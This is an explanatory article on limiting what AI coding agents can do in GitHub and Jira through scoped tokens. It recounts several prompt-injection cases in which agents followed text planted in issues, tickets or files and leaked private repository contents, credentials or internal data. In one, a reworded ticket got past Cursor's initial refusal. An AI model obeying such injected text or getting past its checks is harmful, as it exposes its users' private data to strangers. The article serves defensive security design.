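# Scoped capability tokens for AI coding agents working in project-management systems

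## What an agent's credential allows it to do

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model plans and carries out software work by reading files, running commands, editing code and calling other services. Much of that work begins with a ticket, or issue, in a project-management system (a tracker) such as GitHub, Jira, Linear or GitLab. To read the ticket or comment on it, the agent needs a credential, a piece of data that the tracker's server accepts as proof of permission. Trackers were built for human users, so the most readily available credential usually belongs to a person and allows everything that person can do. A scoped capability token is an unforgeable credential that gives its holder only the authority in one specific grant, which the token carries or points to. The grant is the set of projects, actions, limits and expiry that someone has allowed an agent.

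Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described in a ticket. In the tracker, the agent has to read the ticket and its comments, post a comment on what it changed, and move the ticket to the status for review by a colleague. The agent also needs a separate permission for the code repository, which the same credential may or may not include.

The agent does not need to delete issues, edit other people's comments, invite members, change who can see a project, create further tokens, open the legal department's tickets or publish anything outside the project. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that coding agents had publicly posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. A credential that could write only to one private project would not stop an agent from taking screenshots,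 but that credential alone would not let the agent post them publicly.

### Four credentials for the same ticket

The developer could give the agent any of four credentials. A session cookie is what a browser holds after login. A user token, such as a classic personal access token, is a string that lets software act with all or much of one person's access. An OAuth token is issued when a person allows an app to use their account. It carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read issues" that may or may not be limited to particular projects. The fourth is a capability token for one project.

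| Credential | Projects reached | Actions | Lifetime | What revoking it disrupts | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | All that the person can open | Everything the person can do on the site | Often days or weeks, longer with use | The person's own login | The person |
| User token | All or most that the person can open | All or much of what the person can do | Often months, sometimes no expiry | Every script that shares the token | The person |
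| OAuth token with scopes | Often all that the person can open | Those that the scopes name | Often hours, but the app can usually renew it | The app's other work for that person | The person, the app or both |
| Capability token for one project | One | Those in the grant | Minutes or hours, to suit the task | That task | The agent and the person behind the grant, if the server records both |

The table's entries describe common practice, though services differ. The last row does not depend on the token's format. A token that opens the whole account is not a capability token in the sense used here, even if it is elaborately signed. An OAuth token is one if its grant names a single project and the server enforces that restriction.

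A session cookie rates poorly in every column. It usually gives access to pages that API tokens often cannot reach, such as account settings, billing and the form that creates new tokens. An agent with the cookie, or a thief who has taken it from the agent, may be able to use that form to create a second credential that outlives the session. Logging the person out would then not end the access. Logging out also interrupts the person's own work, which is a reason to delay it. The server cannot easily distinguish the person's clicks from the agent's requests, because both arrive with the same cookie and are logged under the same name. Multi-factor login does not help, because the person completed it before the agent got the session.

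Developers use session cookies anyway because the cookies require no setup. An agent that uses a logged-in browser has the person's session from the first page it opens.

### Capabilities, access lists and the confused deputy

Most services use an access list to decide what a caller may do. For each project or file, the server records which accounts may read or change it. When a request arrives, the server identifies the account that sent it and checks that account against the list. With a capability, the caller instead includes in the request a token that designates a particular object and permits particular actions on it. The idea probably began with a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, according to the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017).

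The two arrangements can record the same permissions, but they behave differently when one program acts for more than one party. Under an access list, the program's authority is typically ambient, meaning that it applies to any request the program makes, without the program choosing which permission to use. The session cookie is a clear example, because the browser normally attaches it to requests to the site regardless of what caused them.

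The classic account of what goes wrong is *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, an architect of capability-based operating systems. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave a compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's directory, SYSX, so that it could store statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

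The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority for them.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need changing whenever a new one was added. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they included fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

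He traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one a given write relied on. Capabilities would let it specify this. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output file. A capability both identifies the file and permits the write, so a user who has no right to the billing file has no capability to pass for it, and the compiler needs no special rule to protect that file.

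Hardy writes that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got more harm than good from the combination. He had a capability system of his own to recommend, but his warning still applies to trackers, which use access lists. A team that wants to add capability tokens to a tracker will often need a gateway, a server-side component that receives the agent's requests, checks them against the grant and passes on only those the grant allows. If the gateway uses its own broad credential to access the tracker, it is a deputy with two sources of authority, as the compiler was.

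### Why an agent is a likely deputy

A language model receives its user's request and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which sentences are instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The agent's authority comes from the developer, but the text may come from any stranger who can file a ticket. The server receives only a request with a valid credential, as happened in a 2025 attack that began with a public GitHub issue.

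Many agents access project trackers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through a server. An MCP server can hide the credential from the model, but a model that can call the server's tools can still act with the credential's permissions.

Injected text gives an attacker more control over an agent than the user at Tymshare had over the compiler. That user controlled a single file name, while injected text can influence which tool the agent calls, on which object and with what content. Hardy's remedy works because the compiler's fixed code always uses the user's capability for the user's output. An agent has no fixed code to make that choice. If it holds one capability for the payments project and another for the payroll project, injected text can lead it to use the second as easily as the first. Explicit choice among permissions,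 which was enough for the compiler, therefore protects an agent only a little. Most of the protection has to come from limiting the permissions the agent holds while it reads text from outsiders.

Telling the agent to stay in one project is worthwhile because it makes stray requests less likely and prevents some pointless errors, but it doesn't change which requests the server accepts. If the token grants access to forty projects and the prompt mentions one, the server will accept a request for any of the forty. Even without an attacker, an agent that misreads a ticket number can use valid credentials to edit the wrong team's issue.

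### Credentials leak from agents' files

A broad token is more worrying because it can leak. In November 2026 Apiiro, an application-security company, published a count of secrets leaked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, but a developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then saves a rule to a settings file in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command instead of a pattern, it includes any password or token in the command as plain text, as iTnews explained in *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

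Claude Code tells Git, the version-control program, to ignore the file, but only in the developer's personal configuration. Apiiro's report, quoted by Cybernews in *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, notes that this doesn't protect a clone on another machine or a folder that later becomes a repository. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives a dummy example of a saved command that lists one project's closed issues, with the access token written out in it. Although the command concerns only one project, anyone who finds the file can use the token for anything its issuer allowed.

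Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. iTnews lists 379 database passwords, 122 service-role keys for the database host Supabase, 43 logins to public servers, 23 Amazon Web Services keys and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm. When Apiiro added older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. menow.fr's *Claude Code* rightly warns against adding the two totals together, since the larger one covers a wider search.

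Apiiro classified the strings by their format and context without testing them, so its figure counts probable secrets, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian, another security firm, checked whether the credentials it found worked. It counted everything that had reached GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files that had since disappeared, and found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 (about one in six) worked when it detected them. Infobae also reports that the monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, a drop GitGuardian could not explain. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that an earlier scan of npm by the security firm Lakera covered roughly 46,500 packages, 428 of which contained the settings file, and that 33 of those files held live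 credentials.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program excludes the file from Git when creating it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file. Scanners do not reliably catch the exposed secrets. Two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, because a password typed into a command often looks like any other word.

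The evidence on trackers is thinner than the headline numbers suggest. The 42 GitHub, GitLab and npm tokens make up about 3% of Apiiro's 1,379 secrets, and some of those are for packages, not tickets. The counts do show that a credential typed into an agent's commands can become public by a route its owner never considered. A capability token can leak in the same way, and whoever finds it can normally use it. It differs in what it gives access to and for how long. Expiry matters because people are slow to revoke credentials. SecurityBrief reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026.

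### A grant for project PAY

A concrete grant makes it easier to compare real systems. Take a fictional company whose payments team keeps its tickets in a project with the key PAY. A developer there asks an agent to fix one of them and gives it a capability token with this grant:

- Project: PAY and no other.
- Actions: read issues, comment on them, and move them to "In review".
- Expiry: 30 minutes after the token's creation.
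- Limit: at most 20 writes, where each comment and each change of status counts as one.

The agent cannot close an issue, because only a human reviewer can move it past "In review". The limit of twenty writes is well above the two or three a ticket should need, and it stops a looping agent before it fills the project with comments. To enforce these limits, the server has to check every request against the grant, in a sensible order, and refuse any request that falls outside it.

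The grant is still broader than Hardy's capability for a single file. It covers every issue in PAY, so injected text in one ticket could lead the agent to comment on another, or to move up to twenty tickets that nobody has worked on into review. A reviewer can undo those changes in a few minutes, but reading is harder to undo. For half an hour the agent can read everything in PAY, including any customer details the team has pasted into tickets. If the agent also has a tool that can send text elsewhere, the grant does not prevent it from sending those details out.

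## GitHub: from whole-account tokens to tokens for chosen repositories

GitHub keeps a project's tickets, which it calls issues, alongside its code in a repository. A token limited to one repository is therefore similar to the grant for project PAY. GitHub has offered such tokens since October 2022. A demonstration from May 2025 shows what can happen when an agent holds a token with broader access.

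### A public issue and a private salary

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security firm Invariant Labs staged on a demo GitHub account. The account had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game, and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about its owner. The owner had connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's own MCP server, and was using Claude 4 Opus, then very new. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository, and the researchers, playing the attacker, opened one that contained a prompt injection.

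The owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read from the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request described the owner's private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

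GitHub worked correctly. The requests to read public issues, read private files and write to a public repository came from an account that was entitled to do all three. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

This was one setup on the researchers' own account, and Invariant gives no success rate. Newer models may resist such text more often, but the credential would have allowed the same requests with any model.

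### Which step a narrower token stops

Invariant concludes that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching its servers, because the fault lies in the design of the agent system as a whole. We can test that claim by supposing the token had covered only the Pac-Man repository. The agent would still have read the planted issue and might still have followed it, but GitHub would have refused its request for a private repository that wasn't on the token's list. The agent could still have opened its pull request, but it would have had nothing from the private repositories to put in it.

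The owner's request to look at open issues needed even less than that, only permission to read issues in one repository. With that permission alone, the agent could not have opened the pull request either.

Invariant's claim holds only while the token is broad. An account-wide token doesn't specify which repository the owner meant the agent to use, so the owner or the software that issues the token has to supply that information. Once the token includes it, GitHub can refuse requests for other repositories without relying on the model. Invariant accepts part of this, and its first recommendation is to limit the agent to the repositories it needs. However, it considers ordinary token permissions too rigid and recommends its own product, Guardrails, so it has a commercial reason to find tokens insufficient.

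A narrow GitHub token still leaves the agent under the attacker's influence. If the agent can also read files on the owner's computer, or has a second MCP server connected to a mailbox, it can publish private information from those sources, which GitHub does not control.

GitHub has since added protections to its MCP server that act on other steps of the attack. GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content from collaborators with push access, who can change the repository's code. GitHub says the filter covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions in public repositories. It would have hidden the planted issue, contrary to a strict reading of Invariant's claim. It would also hide genuine bug reports from the public, so a maintainer who wants an agent to sort those reports cannot use it.

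The server also removes some hidden text by default, such as text inside code blocks that a human reader would not see. An instruction in plain view still gets through. A third measure, which GitHub (2025) announced in August, scans the agent's tool calls in public repositories and blocks any that contain a detected secret, although the user can usually override the block. The scan looks for credentials, so it would probably have missed a salary or a plan to move abroad. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that the server now filters its list of tools by the token's permissions. This prevents some futile calls but adds no new limit, since GitHub would have refused them anyway.

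### One repository per session

Invariant's own remedy is a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. Guardrails compares the agent's tool calls and raises a violation if two name different repositories or owners. In the demonstration, the agent's first call concerned the Pac-Man repository, so the rule would have stopped it from reading the private ones, even though the token allowed it to.

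The rule is stricter than a token's list, because a token that lists both a public and a private repository permits the leak that Invariant showed, from the private repository to the public one. A team that relies on tokens should therefore avoid listing a private repository in the same token as a public one that the agent can write to.

Work that spans repositories becomes harder. A developer who changes a shared library and then the service that uses it needs two sessions, and has to carry over whatever the agent learned in the first. If the developer pastes in the agent's summary, it may bring injected text into the second session.

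The rule also works only if each call specifies its repository. A tool that searches a whole account would need a separate rule. Because the check happens outside GitHub, it applies only to calls that pass through Guardrails, so it would not stop a thief who used the token to call GitHub directly.

### One open repository, a token for all of them

Services sometimes issue a broad token even when the user has already chosen a single repository. GitHub did this with github.dev, a version of the VS Code editor that runs in the browser and opens whichever repository the user is viewing. In June 2026, Askar's *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug* disclosed that a flaw in the editor could expose the token that GitHub passes to it. That token could read and write every repository the user had access to, including private ones. The Next Web's *One click on GitHub.dev is all it takes* (2026)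 described the token's access the same way.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub and develops VS Code, applied a stopgap and then a more complete fix the day after the disclosure. Both changed the editor, and Askar's timeline lists no change to the token. A token limited to the repository the user had open would not have prevented the flaw, but it would have kept an attacker from reaching the user's other private repositories.

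### Fine-grained personal access tokens

GitHub's older user token, now called the classic personal access token, covers all of a user's personal repositories and all repositories in the organisations the user can access. Its scopes limit the kind of action but do not restrict the token to chosen repositories. GitHub (2022) introduced the fine-grained personal access token as an alternative, with more than 50 separate permissions.

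According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the user who creates a fine-grained token makes four main choices:

- The resource owner, which is one user or one organisation. The token cannot cover private repositories that belong to anyone else.
- The repositories, which can be all of that owner's or a selected few.
- The permissions, such as issues or contents (the code itself), mostly with a choice between read and write. Write access always includes read access.
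- The expiry. GitHub's prefilled form accepts 1 to 366 days or no expiry at all, and defaults to 30 days unless the organisation sets a shorter maximum.

The token can only narrow the user's own access. If the user can read a repository but not change it, a write permission on the token has no effect, and if the user loses access to the repository, so does the token. An organisation's owners can require approval for each fine-grained token, and until they approve it, the token can read only public resources. They can also bar classic tokens from the organisation, because a developer in a hurry may otherwise go back to these broader tokens.

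Some of that temptation comes from the limits of fine-grained tokens. They do not work for several organisations at once, for outside collaborators on an organisation's repository, or for GitHub's package registry. They also cannot open project boards that belong to a user account, so an agent cannot use them to move tickets there. Each user can create at most 50, which makes issuing a new one for every ticket impractical. For automation on that scale, GitHub recommends a GitHub App.

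### Installation tokens for GitHub Apps

A GitHub App is an integration with its own identity and permissions. Whoever registers the app chooses the permissions it will request. The owner of an account or organisation then installs it there, for all or some repositories. The installation limits what the app can do in that account, and each installation token can carry all or part of that access.

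As GitHub explains, the app's server first creates a JSON web token, a short signed statement that proves the app's identity. The server sends the JSON web token to GitHub with the installation's ID. The request can also name up to 500 repositories and a set of permissions. GitHub returns the installation token with its expiry time, permissions and, where applicable, repositories. The installation token expires after one hour.

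The repository list and the permissions are both optional. If the app's server leaves either out, the token gets every repository or permission that the installation has. In an organisation that installed the app on all its repositories, leaving out the list by mistake produces a token for all of them. The agent must also never hold the key that signs the JSON web token, because it could then create a broader token.

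A product that uses this mechanism carefully can still confuse customers. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a cloud agent, complained that the agent could not view or create issues, although the app appeared to have permission to do so. Cursor replied that the app requests broad permissions at installation, but the token created for the agent's sandbox is narrower and excludes access to issues. The installation page therefore overstated the agent's access, which is safer than understating it.

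An installation token also doesn't reflect the rights of the person who asked for the work. GitHub states that a request with such a token depends only on the app's permissions. Suppose a contractor with read-only access to a repository asks an agent to change it. If the agent's installation token has write permission, GitHub will accept the change, and the agent becomes a confused deputy even without any injected text. The product that runs the agent therefore has to check the contractor's rights before the agent starts.

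GitHub Apps can avoid this with a user access token, which a person grants by authorising the app to act on their behalf. A request then succeeds only if both the person and the app have the necessary permission. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a coding agent that clones repositories, pushes code and opens pull requests with the user access token, and keeps the installation token for actions the app takes as itself.

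Neither a fine-grained token nor an installation token can express the whole PAY grant. If the payments team kept its tickets in a GitHub repository, the two would compare as follows.

| Term of the grant | Fine-grained personal token | Installation token |
|---|---|---|
| One project | One repository, with all public ones still readable | One repository, with all public ones still readable |
| Read, comment, move to "In review" | Write permission for issues, which also allows opening and closing them | The same |
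| 30 minutes | One day or more | One hour |
| At most 20 writes | No such setting | No such setting |

A status such as "In review" usually belongs to a project board, and on GitHub a board belongs to a user or an organisation. An app needs an organisation permission to change an organisation's boards, so limiting a token to one repository does not limit it to one board. To protect the service, GitHub slows down callers that create content too quickly, but it does not count the writes made for a particular task.

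The token's one-hour lifetime matters less if the software that created the token revokes it when the task ends. Rust Digger's list of GitHub API calls includes one that revokes an installation token and another that suspends a whole installation.

### What GitHub allows its own agent

Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's own coding agent, which runs on GitHub's servers and delivers its changes as pull requests. GitHub controls both the agent and the service that checks its requests, so it can set limits that a token's permissions do not offer. According to GitHub, the agent can push code to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone asked for its help. An installation token cannot be limited to a branch, so other developers have to approximate this restriction with the repository's branch rules.

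The agent cannot run Git commands directly against GitHub, mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. If the repository requires approvals, the person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either. Otherwise, a developer could use the agent to get around the rule that someone else must review their code.

The agent reads issues and pull requests through GitHub's MCP server. According to GitHub, the server's default token has read-only access to the current repository. An agent with that token could not have read the private repositories in Invariant's demonstration. But a repository administrator can replace the token with a broader one and add other MCP servers. The agent uses these servers' tools without asking for approval, so GitHub strongly recommends enabling only specific read-only tools.

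GitHub also restricts the text that influences the agent. Only people with write access to the repository can give it work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. But this restriction concerns comments, so if a maintainer assigns the agent a bug report that a stranger wrote, it presumably receives the stranger's text. GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments from such text, but visible instructions would remain.

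Automations start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person assigning each task. By default, they ignore events caused by people without write access. If an administrator changes this default, the tools chosen for that automation become the main limit on what injected text can make the agent do.

A firewall restricts the agent's internet access, which makes it harder to send private code elsewhere. Each commit (a recorded change to the code) names Copilot as author and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and links to the session's log so that people can investigate later.

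### Public repositories outside the list

A token's repository list restricts access to private repositories much more than to public ones. Every fine-grained personal token includes read access to all public repositories on GitHub. A GitHub App that acts for a user can read public resources without specific permission, and GitHub (2023) extended this to its GraphQL API even where nobody has installed the app.

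Reading public material leaks nothing by itself, since anyone can list a public repository's issues without logging in, as GitHub documents. The danger is that an agent may open a stranger's public issue and follow instructions in it, which a token for one private repository does not prevent.

Write access is more serious because an agent that can read a private repository and open issues in public ones can publish what it has read. According to GitHub's documentation, any user who can read a repository can create an issue in it, which for a public repository means everyone with an account, but a fine-grained token needs write permission for issues. The documentation also lists as a gap that fine-grained personal tokens cannot contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member. Classic tokens don't have this limit. It is a useful safeguard for agents, but GitHub plans to remove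 it, so a team that depends on it should watch how GitHub does so.

The best evidence on installation tokens is a developer's report, Haulos's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*. Haulos is developing Airut, a system that lets people give Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. He created an installation token for two repositories, but it could also create an issue in a third repository, which was public. He attributes this to a general policy that any authenticated user, including an app, may open issues in any public repository.

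Haulos's single case does not quite establish that policy, though he may be right about it. The third repository belonged to the same organisation, which had installed the app for all its repositories, and GitHub's page on creating issues does not mention such an exception to a token's list. A team can test this by trying to open a harmless issue in two of its own public repositories outside the token's list, one of them in an account where the app is not installed. Until then, it should assume that a token limited to private repositories can still post in public ones.

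### Airut's two remedies

Airut supplements GitHub's token with a proxy, an intermediary program that inspects each of the agent's network requests. The agent holds only a substitute credential, which the proxy exchanges for the real token, so a copy of the substitute is useless outside the sandbox. The proxy also removes unexpected credentials, because an attacker might otherwise give the agent a token for the attacker's own account. The proxy checked the web address and method of each GitHub request to limit access to listed repositories, but this filter let a request reach a repository outside the list.

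The address of a request to GitHub's REST API is enough to identify the repository, because it contains the names of the owner and the repository. GitHub's GraphQL API receives all requests at one address and takes the target from the body of the request. Haulos could not simply block the GraphQL API, because GitHub's command-line program uses it for routine work such as listing pull requests.

Airut 0.24.0 added two checks. The first is an object-level check, meaning that it concerns the particular issue or file in a request. GitHub gives each object, such as an issue or a comment, an identifier that means little to a human reader. The proxy finds these identifiers in the body of a GraphQL request, works out which repository each object belongs to, and rejects the request if that repository is not on the token's list. A GraphQL query can also give a repository's owner and name in plain text,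 so a complete filter has to read both forms.

The second check is a list of permitted operations. For example, the operator can let the agent read issues and add comments but leave out the operation that creates issues, so the agent can't create one even in its own repository. This is closer to the PAY grant than GitHub's write permission for issues, which covers commenting, opening and closing together. If GitHub later adds a new operation, it stays blocked until the operator adds it to the list.

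The agent needs both checks because the list of operations alone would let it post a permitted comment in the wrong repository, and the identifier check alone would let it close or rewrite any issue in the right one.

Haulos acknowledges that the identifier check works only for GitHub. Every other service would need its own check, and each addition to the proxy is more code in which an attacker may find a bug. He expects most teams to accept some of these risks, which he thinks may be reasonable, since a leak through a public issue is probably not the largest gap in their defences. He also suggests that GitHub has decided against giving agents tokens at all, since its Agentic Workflows keep operations such as creating a pull request outside the agent's sandbox.

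Even a token that works in only one repository can have effects beyond it. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs workflows that execute code from a repository on events such as a push. That code normally has open network access and may receive the repository's stored secrets. A GitHub App needs a separate permission to edit the files that define workflows, but an existing workflow may still run other code that the agent has changed. Airut runs such workflows in its own sandbox. By default, Copilot cloud agent's workflows wait until someone with write access approves them, but this helps only if that person reads the changes first.

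## Jira: tickets written by outsiders and scopes that name no project

Atlassian, which makes Jira and the Confluence wiki, offers agents scopes that specify an app and a kind of action, such as writing in Jira, but not a project. The account behind the token determines which projects the agent can reach. A GitHub token, by contrast, can list the repositories it covers.

That matters most where outsiders write tickets, which many companies invite them to do. Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support-desk product, gives customers and partners a web portal where they can file and follow their own requests without seeing the rest of the company's Jira.

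### A support ticket answered with internal data

Atlassian released its own MCP server in May 2025. The next month, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks, a network-security company, demonstrated an attack through the support portal in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*. Playing an outsider who could only file tickets, they submitted one containing a prompt injection. When a support engineer handled the ticket using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected to Atlassian's server, the model followed the injected text, gathered internal data from Jira Service Management and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

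The attack used the support engineer's authority, and the outsider never contacted the MCP server. Jira's permission checks worked, because the engineer was allowed to read the data and reply to the ticket. Nothing checked whether internal data could go into a ticket that an outsider reads.

Waizel and colleagues do not give a success rate or report a reply from Atlassian. Their web search found many companies with public portals but did not show how many let an agent handle the tickets. In a general note to customers about MCP, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and suggests precautions.

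The Cato researchers also describe an attack they did not stage, in which someone takes over a partner's account and uses injected text to add a comment with a malicious link to every open issue. A token for one project would keep those comments inside that project, and the limit in the PAY grant would stop them after twenty. The researchers instead recommend a rule in Cato's own product that blocks or flags MCP calls that create, add or edit something. That rule could have stopped the write to the ticket, but if it blocked every such call, a coding agent could not comment on its changes.

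In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*, the programmer Simon Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta", meaning that the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. A narrower token mainly reduces the private data the agent can reach.

### A ticket that led to the developer's files

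Coding agents pose a further problem because they can usually read files on the developer's computer as well as tickets. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test that connected the code editor Cursor to Jira through an MCP server. Marina Simakov did the research, which was published on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025). Simakov notes that many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from Zendesk, a customer-support platform. An outsider who emails a support address can therefore get text to a developer's agent.

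Cursor refused her first malicious ticket, citing security practice. After she reworded it, the agent found a token stored in the repository and sent it out. In a second test, it found dummy Amazon Web Services credentials outside the repository, although she had turned on the External-File Protection setting, which did not prevent reading. For that test she had set Cursor to ask for approval before acting, so the credentials never left her machine.

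In both tests, the agent acted with the developer's authority, mostly on the developer's own computer. The malicious text came through Jira, and the agent could send the secret out in a comment on the ticket or in a web request. A Jira token limited to one project would therefore not have protected the files, and a token without permission to comment would have blocked only the first route. Protecting the files takes a sandbox that prevents the agent from accessing them.

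Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June. Three days later Cursor called it a known issue and advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content and to list sensitive files in an ignore file. Zenity considers the ignore file a best-effort measure. Zenity's timeline includes no report to Atlassian and no change to Jira.

### Rovo, with everything its user can open

Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, searches Jira, Confluence and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365 with the signed-in user's permissions. Two findings from 2026 show what one person's full access can expose, although Rovo's chat is not a coding agent.

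*RovoBlast* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a link that put an attacker's text into Rovo's chat. A single click by a signed-in user made Rovo act on the text, collect data that the user could open and send it to an outside server. Varonis found no warning or request for confirmation. The attack used that user's authority, and Rovo did not check whether the user had written or approved the prompt.

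Atlassian fixed this flaw on its own servers on 8 July, and the person who reported it confirmed the fix, according to The Hacker News (2026), which cites the record on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. The demonstration attack had obtained a private API key from a Confluence page.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar result using an uploaded file. A user uploads a document that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to a web address and opens it, which sends the data to whoever runs that site. Rovo is again acting with the user's authority, and no check stops it from opening an address that it has just composed from private data.

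PromptArmor, an AI-security company, found that the attack still worked after an administrator turned off web search for the whole organisation. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens web addresses. An administrator who relied on the setting's name would have thought it blocked this route to the web.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing more, and published its findings on 5 August with the flaw still open. The Hacker News found no later update as of 8 August and could not tell whether the July fix affected this route. It also notes that only PromptArmor has reported the bypass of the web-search setting.

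An Atlassian spokesperson told SecurityWeek, which published *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, that the company was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in further solutions. Atlassian compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. A support desk can't follow that advice, because its job is to read what strangers send.

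Varonis recommends disconnecting services that Rovo does not need and preventing it from accessing legal, HR and finance material. This limits the damage however the attacker's text reaches Rovo.

### How Atlassian's MCP server authorises agents

An outside agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, needs its own credential for Atlassian's hosted MCP server. The server accepts three kinds. For interactive use, Atlassian recommends OAuth 2.1, in which a person approves the connection on a consent screen. Atlassian's *Configure OAuth 2.1* explains that this screen determines which apps and scopes the agent gets. For unattended work, the agent can use a personal API token or a service account key, but an administrator has to allow these first because they are off by default.

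Under all three, the agent is limited to the existing permissions of the account it uses, according to Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization*. Atlassian's *Configuring authentication via API token* and administrator guides explain the other controls, which depend on the credential.

| Control | OAuth 2.1 token | Personal API token | Service account key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account whose permissions apply | The person who consents | The person who creates it | The service account |
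| Bound to one Atlassian site | Yes | No | No |
| Domain allowlist | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| IP allowlist | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Data security policies | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |

A site is one organisation's instance of Jira, Confluence or both, and each has an identifier called a cloud ID. An API token has no fixed cloud ID, so the client supplies one where a tool needs it. If a consultant's account can open the sites of three customers, a personal token may work on all three. In February 2026 Atlassian was exploring filters for sites and products, but its September documentation still lists as a limitation that API tokens are not tied to a site.

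The domain allowlist controls which AI tools may connect by checking the address to which OAuth returns the user after consent. API tokens involve no such step, so the main restriction on where a stolen token works is the IP allowlist, if the organisation has set one up.

The easiest way to create a personal token also gives it broad scopes. In March 2026 a user on Atlassian's forum quoted a setup link that opened the token form with every scope and the longest expiry selected. The September instructions still offer a link that preselects the scopes they list, including scopes for deleting issues and managing projects.

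### Five Jira scopes, none for a project

The scope for reading Jira, `read:jira:agent-interface`, consists of an action, an app and a label for the agents' interface, with no field for a project. Jira has five such scopes, and Atlassian's *Supported tools* lists the tools each one gives access to.

| Scope | What the agent can do | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open issues, comments, change histories, boards and attachments | Available |
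| Search | Find issues with JQL, Jira's query language | Available |
| Write | Create and edit issues, change their status, add or edit comments, attach files, manage sprints and releases | Available |
| Delete | Permanently delete issues, comments and attachments | Off until an administrator enables it |
| Manage | Create projects, change their settings and screens | Off until an administrator enables it |

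An agent for the PAY grant needs the read scope to open tickets and the write scope to comment on them and move them to "In review". If its account can open forty projects, both scopes apply in all forty. The write scope also lets the agent create issues, rewrite issue descriptions and close sprints where the account's permissions allow.

Atlassian's *Rovo MCP Server only returns Teamwork Graph tools when using API Token* explains that the server filters its list of tools by the credential's scopes. An agent without the write scope normally doesn't see the comment tool. But the filter can't separate projects, because the same tool opens tickets in both the PAY project and the payroll project.

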